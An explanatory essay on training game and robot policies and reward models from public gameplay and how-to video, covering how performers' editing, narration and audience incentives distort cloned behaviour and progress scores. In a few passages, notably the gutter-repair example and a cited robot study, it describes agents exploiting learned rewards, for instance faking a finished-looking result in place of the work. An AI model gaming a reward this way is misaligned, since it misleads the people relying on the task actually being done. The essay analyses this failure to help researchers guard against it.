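A video of a game rarely shows which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. They paid people to play while software recorded every keypress and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting the player's next move, because a jump can be identified from the surrounding frames without knowing why the player jumped.

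The inverse model correctly identified 90.6% of keypresses in paid players' gameplay that was excluded from its training data. Baker and colleagues used it to label about 70,000 hours of public video, then trained a policy to imitate the labeled actions. Without further training, the policy chopped down trees, hunted animals and climbed by building pillars under itself. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

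*Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) warns that an average like 90.6% can mask failures on rarely used keys. Gestures to viewers are probably rare, and people paid to play alone have little reason to make them, so an inverse model may mislabel them. Those errors would accidentally remove some of the performance from the training data, though nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

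Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used videos in which creators display a picture of a game controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. Their software finds the controller by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 templates, and a second model reads the buttons and joysticks. In recordings with known inputs, it read the buttons correctly 96% of the time and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. They then masked the controller so that the policy could not learn to read the inputs from it. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning play in the shooter Quake, stresses that NitroGen's labels come from reading the display and not from an inverse dynamics model.

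They collected 71,000 hours of video from 818 creators and kept the stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. That left 40,000 hours covering more than 1,000 games. The resulting policy, NitroGen, completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten games. To see whether its abilities carried over to a new game, they left one game out of the training data and then gave the policy 30 hours of it. Compared with a model trained from scratch on the same 30 hours, the policy succeeded up to 52% more often in combat, 25% more often in navigation and 5% more often in tasks peculiar to the game. (These gains are relative. An improvement of 52% would raise a success rate of 25% to 38%.)

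In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Pixels2Play, on footage of paid players whose inputs they recorded and on public videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model. By their own mostly informal assessment, it plays simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS games about as well as a human novice.

### Who was playing, and for whom

Baker and colleagues found their public videos with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "let's play minecraft episode 1". Many of the players were therefore presenting a series or teaching newcomers. The paid players had no viewers. Their employer paid them $20 an hour and, for much of the work, told them only to play "like you normally would".

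The players in NitroGen's videos are performers almost by definition, since they display their controller inputs for viewers. That display made the videos useful to researchers, so by using them, researchers also selected players who wanted others to see how they play. The display software's early users were mostly speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, though other expert and casual players now use it too. A speedrunner may ignore most of what a game offers because it would slow them down.

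Yue and colleagues chose which games their paid players played. For the public half of the data, a commercial AI model selected relevant videos based on their titles, descriptions and thumbnails. Creators write titles and design thumbnails to attract viewers, so this method may favour creators who are good at it.

None of the three papers investigates why the creators filmed themselves or how much they earned, which is reasonable because the researchers wanted a policy that could play. Readers therefore have to infer viewers' influence on these policies from experiments with other purposes.

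### Skill, style and choice

A cloned policy can learn three things from a recording. *Skill* is the ability to do a task, such as digging a tunnel without falling into lava. *Style* is how the performer does it, for example hurriedly or with pauses to look at the view. *Choice* is what the performer attempts, such as digging a tunnel instead of going fishing.

An audience probably distorts the skills shown in a video less than the performer's style or choice of task. Collecting a log in Minecraft takes about 60 consecutive attack commands whether or not anyone is watching. But the game lets players choose whether to build a castle or pick flowers, and that choice can easily depend on what they expect viewers to enjoy. Style falls in between, because a task usually leaves some room to be quick, careful or theatrical. Touch Polin's cassava video would be good evidence of how to strip a root,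 but poor evidence of how fast she works off camera and almost no evidence of what she would rather be doing.

Skill can still suffer if creators publish only what went well. A copied policy makes small mistakes that take it into situations its examples never covered, where it makes bigger ones. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained agents to reach one of three launch pads in the team game Bleeding Edge. An agent trained only on 300 hand-picked successes failed about 20% of the time. One that had first learned from 9,875 hours of unfiltered matches failed about 10% of the time and was often better at getting back on course. Some of the benefit may have come from having more data. But if agents learn from mistakes and recoveries, editing them out makes a video less useful for training as well as making the performer look better.

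NitroGen's results fit the idea that skill transfers well, but they cannot show what the policy learned about choosing what to do. Magne and colleagues deliberately picked tasks in which the opening image made the goal clear. The policy also sees only one frame at a time, so it is very unlikely to have learned a creator's plan for a whole session. It could have learned smaller choices, such as whether to fight an enemy or run past it. A policy that always headed for the exit might disappoint someone who wanted a companion to explore a game with, though the published tests do not cover this prediction.

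### Public video against paid play

Baker and colleagues came closest to comparing public and paid play. While training their policy on public video, they checked how well it predicted what paid players did. Its predictions of public play kept improving through 30 passes over the data, but its predictions of paid play started to worsen after seven. One explanation is that public and paid players do different things. If so, the policy was learning habits that people don't have when they play without viewers.

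Larger models learned the public videos best but were worse than smaller ones at predicting paid play. The evidence mostly suggests that this was because the recordings looked different, rather than because the players had different preferences. The paid players had to use the game's darkest brightness setting, while many online videos are brighter. After a few steps of training on separate paid recordings of people building houses, all the models got better at predicting ordinary paid play, and the largest became the best. A model can probably adjust to a darker picture faster than it can learn new preferences. Still, the house recordings came from paid players too, so they could also have taught the models something about how paid players behave.

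In a second comparison, Baker and colleagues trained the policy further on either public videos whose descriptions suggested the player was starting a new world or the recordings of paid house-building.

| Change from the original policy | After public "new world" videos | After paid house-building |
|---|---|---|
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks made | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
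| Crafting tables made | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| New kinds of tool | None | Wooden and stone |

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of entertaining viewers, because the public and paid recordings also differed in other ways. The paid players were assigned to build a house in ten minutes, and their recordings included the true keypresses and came from the same game software as the test. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

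Yue and colleagues' results suggest that play in paid recordings and play in public video have a lot in common. They trained one model on a tenth of their paid recordings and another on the same tenth plus public video, then tested both on other paid recordings. Adding the public video lowered *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the players' actions, from 1.40 to 1.08. This is roughly equivalent to giving the correct action a probability of 93% instead of 71%. A model trained on all the paid recordings did slightly better still, which Yue and colleagues attribute to errors in the inferred labels and remaining differences between the two sources.

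Easy predictions dominate measures like this, however. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance, 2025) reports that over 90% of the actions in its recordings of play simply repeated the one before. At 20 actions a second, ten minutes of play contains 12,000 actions, and perhaps a dozen begin something new. A model could get all twelve wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A model trained on public video could therefore predict the next keypress very accurately even if the video is a bad guide to what people choose to do when they play alone.

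A better experiment would recruit people playing the same version of the game and use the treehouse builder's lottery to decide which sessions each person records for viewers and which in private. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a policy on the published sessions and another on the private ones. They could give both copies the same task to compare skill and style, and run them without a task to compare what they choose to do. The 420 hours of house-building cost about $8,000, so two sets of that size would cost around $16,000. Both copies would start with whatever the original policy had learned from public video, but any difference between them beyond chance would still be due to whether the new recordings were made for viewers.

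Some of NitroGen's training frames contain livestream chats and requests to subscribe, and Magne and colleagues have released the trained policy. An even easier test may be to paste a chat window into a frame and see whether the policy plays differently. If it does, it may have learned how people play for a live audience, or only that people who show their chat play differently for other reasons.

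### Can later training replace the inherited choices?

Engineers seldom rely on copying alone. They can filter the videos, give instructions to the policy, or train it further with a reward they choose. One could argue that the performers' incentives hardly matter because the copied policy is only a starting point.

Filtering has so far done little to remove the influence of performers' incentives. Baker and colleagues removed footage showing the player's face, a channel logo or a subscribe button, but a player who leaves these out may be just as keen to entertain. Filters can also introduce preferences. NitroGen's filter removes stretches in which the player presses no buttons for more than half the time, which could exclude cautious players who often stop to look around. Without some filter of this kind, the policy learns to stand still too often. Baker and colleagues had earlier deleted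 every moment of inactivity, an approach *Game-TARS* criticizes because players sometimes need to wait.

Filtering works when engineers can see the choice they want to change. Jelley and colleagues' original clone used the middle launch pad most often, as the human players did. After further training on 100 successful runs to each pad, it used all three more evenly.

Instructions have had mixed success in steering these policies. Baker and colleagues trained a version of their policy on what creators said in their videos, so that it would respond to sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood". It collected more wood, seeds or dirt when told to, and travelled further when told to explore. But it did not respond to requests to hunt or gather flowers, and it showed no clear sign of building a house when told to. When the researchers gave it materials for a stone pickaxe and asked for a wooden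 one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most players would. That habit probably comes more from the usefulness of stone pickaxes than from viewers, but a habit that viewers had encouraged could be just as hard to override with instructions.

Those results are from 2022, and later systems aim to follow instructions much better. *Game-TARS* describes a model trained partly on gameplay from paid players who explained their thinking aloud, then trained further to follow instructions. But NitroGen takes no instructions, and instruction following was still a goal for Pixels2Play in 2025. Even a policy that follows instructions perfectly needs some way to settle what they leave open. A policy cloned from cooking videos and told to "make dinner" still has to choose what to make and how fussily to present it.

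Reinforcement learning can greatly change a policy's choices. Baker and colleagues rewarded a policy for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. Before this training, the policy could make nothing more advanced than a crafting table. After about 1.4 million ten-minute games, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and a diamond one in 2.5%. A policy that hadn't first learned by copying earned almost no reward.

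To stop the policy forgetting what it had copied, they penalised it for departing from the original. The effect is easiest to see in a single choice. Let $p(a)$ be the original probability of option $a$, $r(a)$ its new reward and $\rho$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under their form of penalty is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\rho\,p(a)}{\lambda - r(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an engineer rewards the treehouse builder's clone with 1 for a repair and nothing for a build. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the strength Baker and colleagues started with, builds fall from 82% to about 16%. They weakened the penalty as training went on, to about 0.027 by the end, and at that strength builds fall to about 2%.

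But if the engineer rewards any job done well, and the clone does both equally well, $r$ is the same for both options and the clone still chooses builds 82% of the time. The new reward replaces the inherited preference only where it favours one option over another. Baker and colleagues wanted the policy to fall back on human habits whenever the reward gave it no guidance. Without the penalty, the policy learned to collect only the four simplest items, probably because it forgot its other skills before they could earn a reward.

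Jelley and colleagues' experiment shows another limit. They used reinforcement learning to train their agent to go to a chosen launch pad. After a day of training to go left, it did so reliably, but after a day of training to go right, it reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time. The agent started each game at one of four points, and from the two on the right it had almost never gone to the right-hand pad, so it had few chances to earn a reward for doing so. The imbalance arose when the researchers fine-tuned a clone of ordinary matches on 300 chosen examples. Without that fine-tuning, the clone learned left and right about equally well, so the human players were not the main cause.

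Training the agent first on the best 20% of its own attempts fixed the problem, and it then learned to go right reliably too. The researchers could make this fix because they knew which pad they wanted and could see when the agent missed it. An engineer who hasn't noticed that a cooking policy cloned from video favors dishes that look good on camera has no reason to correct it.

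## What reward and progress models learn from edited video

An engineer can correct a cloned policy with a reward, but writing a reward for every household task is slow. Researchers therefore train models on video of people and use the models' scores to reward robots and game-playing agents. If the people in the video were performing, the reward may favour the same camera-friendly cooking that the cloned policy learned.

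### Three ways to score behaviour

One method is to judge whether two clips show the same task. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a model called DVD to do this. Each training example has two clips of one task, $d$ and $d'$, and a clip of a different task, $d^-$. The model $R$ gives any pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of

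$$-\ln R(d,d') - \ln\big(1-R(d,d^-)\big)$$

To use DVD, someone gives the robot a video of a person doing the task. A second model predicts what the robot's camera would see after each of many possible action sequences, and the robot carries out the sequence whose prediction DVD rates as most similar to the video. Adding human clips to the robot training data raised the success rate in unfamiliar settings and on unfamiliar tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points.

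Chen, Nair and Finn mention YouTube as a motivation, but they trained DVD on crowd-sourced clips of short, labelled actions. If trained on YouTube videos with the same objective, DVD could learn the conventions of a genre. A habit peculiar to one task, such as digging pools by hand, would help it tell tasks apart, whereas a thumbs-up that ends every kind of video would not.

*RoboDemo* (2026) describes a scoring model, similar to DVD, that rates how well a reference video suits a requested task. A video can show its own task being completed and still be a poor reference because the objects differ or steps are missing, and cuts often remove steps. The robot uses the score to choose a demonstration to follow, not as a training reward.

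A second method predicts progress from the order of frames. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, a 2025 paper, took a starting frame $i$, a later frame $j$ and a goal frame $g$ from a video of an expert, and labelled the progress at $j$ as

$$\delta = \frac{j-i}{g-i}$$

The model takes the three frames as input and predicts a bell curve for $\delta$. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between this curve and a target curve centred on the label. The robot's reward is the predicted progress minus a penalty for uncertainty. The method assumes that experts always move towards the goal.

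Newer progress models add other kinds of supervision. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames as $t/T$, and also trains its model to predict which of two videos better completes a task. This lets the model learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. *Event2Reward* (2026) combines time-based labels with training on whether progress has recently risen, stayed level or fallen.

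The third method matches video to text. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 pairs of 16-second Minecraft clips and the words spoken during them, all from narrated YouTube videos. If $v$ is the list of numbers that represents a clip, and $w_k$ represents the $k$th text in a batch, with $w_1$ the right one, training minimises

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(v\cdot w_1/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(v\cdot w_k/\lambda)}$$

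where $\lambda$ is a constant. This is the noisy-choice rule again, applied to picking the right words for a clip, and a second term does the same for picking the right clip for the words. An agent told to shear a sheep then gets a reward based on how well its last 16 frames match that instruction.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPReward, a 2026 method that needs no reward training. TOPReward queries an existing vision-language model about whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

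### A 60-minute repair in 10 minutes

Suppose the treehouse builder films herself mending a gutter. The repair takes 58 minutes, and she then spends two minutes pouring water down the roof to reveal that the gutter no longer leaks. In her ten-minute published video, she cuts the repair to six minutes and stretches the reveal to four with slow motion and extra angles.

A model that equates elapsed video with progress rates the task as 60% complete at the end of the repair, when 97% of the work is done. It attributes the remaining 40% to the reveal, which accounts for about 3% of the work.

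Suppose a robot earns reward for each rise in progress. The repair earns 0.6 over 58 minutes and the reveal earns 0.4 over two, so a minute of pouring water earns about 19 times as much as a minute of mending. If the robot could make an unmended gutter look like the one in the reveal, it would earn reward faster by skipping the repair. Engineers who used the model to filter training videos, keeping only those that reached 80%, would also throw out a perfect repair by someone who packed up and left without a reveal.

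Trimming the ending would help. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues noticed that some people left the camera running after finishing a task, so they checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. But creators' reveals vary in length, so ten samples may not be enough to predict the length of the next one. Trimming also leaves the earlier cuts in place. If the builder cut 40 minutes of scraping to one minute and 18 minutes of fitting to five, the fitting would account for 83% of the progress in the trimmed video, although it took 31% of the repair time.

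Even the 3% figure for the reveal is right only if progress means time spent. Zhang and colleagues argue that progress models should not assume a fixed rate, because progress can jump suddenly when a major step is finished and plateau for a long time during waiting or careful alignment. If the builder spent 20 of the 60 minutes waiting for sealant to dry, a model trained on the uncut recording would count the wait as a third of the progress, so cutting it would improve the labels.

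### Failures, suspense and narration

Cuts usually change how far apart two moments are without changing which came first. A model that learned only the order of frames would therefore be less affected by uneven cutting. However, many videos open with a glimpse of the finished result, such as a mended gutter, which a time-based label marks as zero progress.

Cuts also remove mistakes, and a reward model needs examples of mistakes to recognise them. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded robots scanning and storing medicine bottles and marked 400 errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. The errors lasted less than two seconds on average and made up about 3% of the annotated frames, so an editor could cut them all without viewers missing much.

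Wang and colleagues kept the errors and labelled progress as falling during each one. They also divided each task into stages and gave each stage a fixed share of the progress, however long it lasted. Their model, REMORA, tracked progress more accurately than an earlier stage-based model. Annotators could use the same approach to give the gutter reveal 3% of the progress even if it filled half the video. But someone would have to choose the shares, and annotators couldn't label mistakes that the editor had deleted.

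Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues create some artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards. This teaches a model that progress can decrease, but real accidents look different. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a dropped object falls forwards in time.

Suspense creates the opposite problem by adding footage without progress. If the builder talks for two minutes before fitting the last bracket, a time-based label rises throughout the talk, and a robot might learn that hesitating is rewarded. YouTubers who wanted to pass the ten-minute mark to show more ads had an extra reason to stretch their videos this way.

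Narration mostly affects models that match video to text. A Minecraft player may discuss plans for a castle, or thank a sponsor, while chopping wood. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) called the match between words and pictures in MineCLIP's training videos "totally a catastrophe". They transcribed the speech again, selected passages that mentioned important objects, split clips at changes of scene and kept the half of the clips whose words and pictures matched best. But they judged the match with MineCLIP, so any convention it had already learned from narrators could survive the cleaning.

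The CLIP4MC paper reports that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, whatever the agent was doing to it. This makes sense if narrators in the training videos often mention a sheep that is on screen when nobody is shearing it. The CLIP4MC model treats the target's size in the picture as a sign of progress, because players normally approach an object before using it. In ordinary filmed video, a dramatic close-up would also enlarge the target, so the same method would count it as progress.

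### Do current models follow the clock?

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, many of which failed or undid their own work. In one video, a robot meant to reshelve books knocks the shelf over. Of the nine evaluators whose scores they plotted, five lowered the score when the shelf fell, but two ended up giving a higher score than before.

No evaluator reliably tracked losses of progress. Robometer detected 87% of the moments when the task advanced but only 26% of those when it went backwards. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the models follow elapsed time when it diverges from the state of the task.

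Scores for finished attempts were more accurate. The best evaluators picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. TOPReward did worse than chance. An engineer choosing between finished attempts may therefore be able to use a model whose scores are unreliable during the task.

The videos in this test were unedited robot recordings, so the test doesn't measure how much harm a creator's editing does. Researchers could measure that by training one copy of a progress model on a creator's published videos and another on the raw footage of the same jobs, then testing both on new, unedited footage. AI companies already buy unused footage from creators, so they may have much of the material for this experiment.

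### Doing, showing and entertaining

Unedited recordings of people simply doing a task are not always the best source for learning rewards. In *Showing versus Doing*, Mark Ho and colleagues (2016) studied how people behave when they want someone to learn from them. Participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Compared with participants who were simply doing the task, those teaching it tended to choose routes that revealed more about the colours. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method learned better from the teachers, even though it makes no allowance for teaching.

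A robot that allows for teaching can learn even more, but it can also wrongly assume that a person who is just working is teaching. Suppose a robot must decide whether to level a shelf. It loses 1 point for levelling the shelf. If it leaves the shelf uneven, it loses 5 points if the owner cares whether the shelf is level and none if she doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The robot has watched the owner put up another shelf. An owner who is just doing the job uses a spirit level 30% of the time if she cares and 10% if she doesn't. An owner who is teaching uses it 90% of the time if she cares and 5% if she doesn't.

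If the robot sees no spirit level and assumes she was just doing the job, it should put the chance that she cares at 44%, and level the shelf to be safe. If it assumes she was teaching, it should put the chance at 10% and not bother. The average costs are:

| | Robot assumes doing | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is doing | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Owner is teaching | 1.00 | 0.73 |

If a robot treats a worker as a teacher, its loss nearly doubles because it infers too much from what she left out. The opposite mistake only leaves some of the teacher's information unused.

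*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that whenever a person and a robot want the same outcome, mistaking a teacher for someone simply doing the task never has a worse result than the reverse mistake. A robot that assumes the person is simply doing the task does at least as well with a teacher, who chooses actions that help it, as with someone who isn't teaching. It is also the best robot to pair with someone who isn't teaching, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better with that person. Experiments with human data supported the result and suggested that the assumption of teaching is sensitive to exactly how people behave.

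The proof does not cover entertainers, whose interests can differ from the learner's. A teacher would show a working gutter early on, but the builder may hide it until the end to keep people watching. A robot that treats her as a teacher could infer that the reveal matters most because she spent four minutes pouring water. A robot that assumes she is just doing a job could make the same mistake, since it would think she chose to spend that long on it.

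### Comparing the footage

Most sources of video mix these aims to some extent, and many tutorials are also meant to entertain. Roughly, though, they are likely to mislead a progress model in different ways:

| | Edited public video | Video made for learners | Unedited wearable-camera video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a step takes up a lot of video | Viewers enjoy it | Learners find it hard | It took a long time |
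| What is often missing | Dull steps and failures | Steps learners already know | Whatever the camera didn't face |
| What may get too much credit | The reveal | Explanations | Waiting and repetition |

Wearable-camera footage at least keeps the real durations, although people paid to record themselves may still perform for the camera. Ayalew and colleagues trained PROGRESSOR on such kitchen footage, then used its scores to help a real robot learn from demonstrations, even when half of them were failures. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that recent successes with robot reward models do not show whether feedback learned from this kind of human video would bring the same benefits.

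Real durations can also mislead because people and robots work at different speeds. *HOST* (2026) tested robots that follow a human video and found that matching the robot to the video by clock time paired different stages of the task, so it matches them by progress instead.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns from wearable-camera video how points on objects move between frames. The model rewards a robot when objects move as predicted, rather than using the time left in a video as a measure of value. Robots trained this way, starting from ten demonstrations on the robot itself, matched or outperformed those trained with earlier methods. The length of a reveal should affect such a model less, although a sudden cut would still look like a jump.

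### When the distortion is harmless

A distorted progress score does little harm if people have already chosen the task and something other than the score checks whether the agent succeeded. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP this way for several Minecraft tasks. The game determined whether the agent had succeeded and rewarded it for success, while MineCLIP guided it along the way.

| Success rate | MineCLIP guidance | Hand-written guidance | Success reward only |
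|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |

MineCLIP's guidance seems to have been much less useful for sheep than for cows, though results varied a lot between training runs. The game's own check showed the poor results, whatever their cause.

For more open-ended tasks, such as digging a hole, MineCLIP both rewarded the agent and estimated how often it had succeeded. It agreed almost perfectly with human judges on 200 recordings of each task. But the judges had selected those recordings as clear successes and failures, so the test may have missed behaviour that an agent could discover by training to raise its score. Learned rewards carry this risk. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a study in which training against a fixed reward model made a robot succeed more often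 but also handle the wrong object more often.

Engineers can reduce the risk by using progress only for reward shaping, as *Event2Reward* does. The robot then receives the change in estimated progress at each step (with no discounting), in addition to its reward for real success. Shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, as long as the estimate is set to the same value at the end of every attempt. The robot therefore gains nothing overall from the reveal, even if the model scores it at 40%, though bad guidance can still slow its learning. PROGRESSOR uses estimated progress as the reward itself, so it lacks this protection.

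Both safeguards need a separate way to recognise success, such as a leak sensor for the gutter. A robot meant to use videos to learn which jobs people want done has no equivalent check, because what people want is what it is trying to find out.
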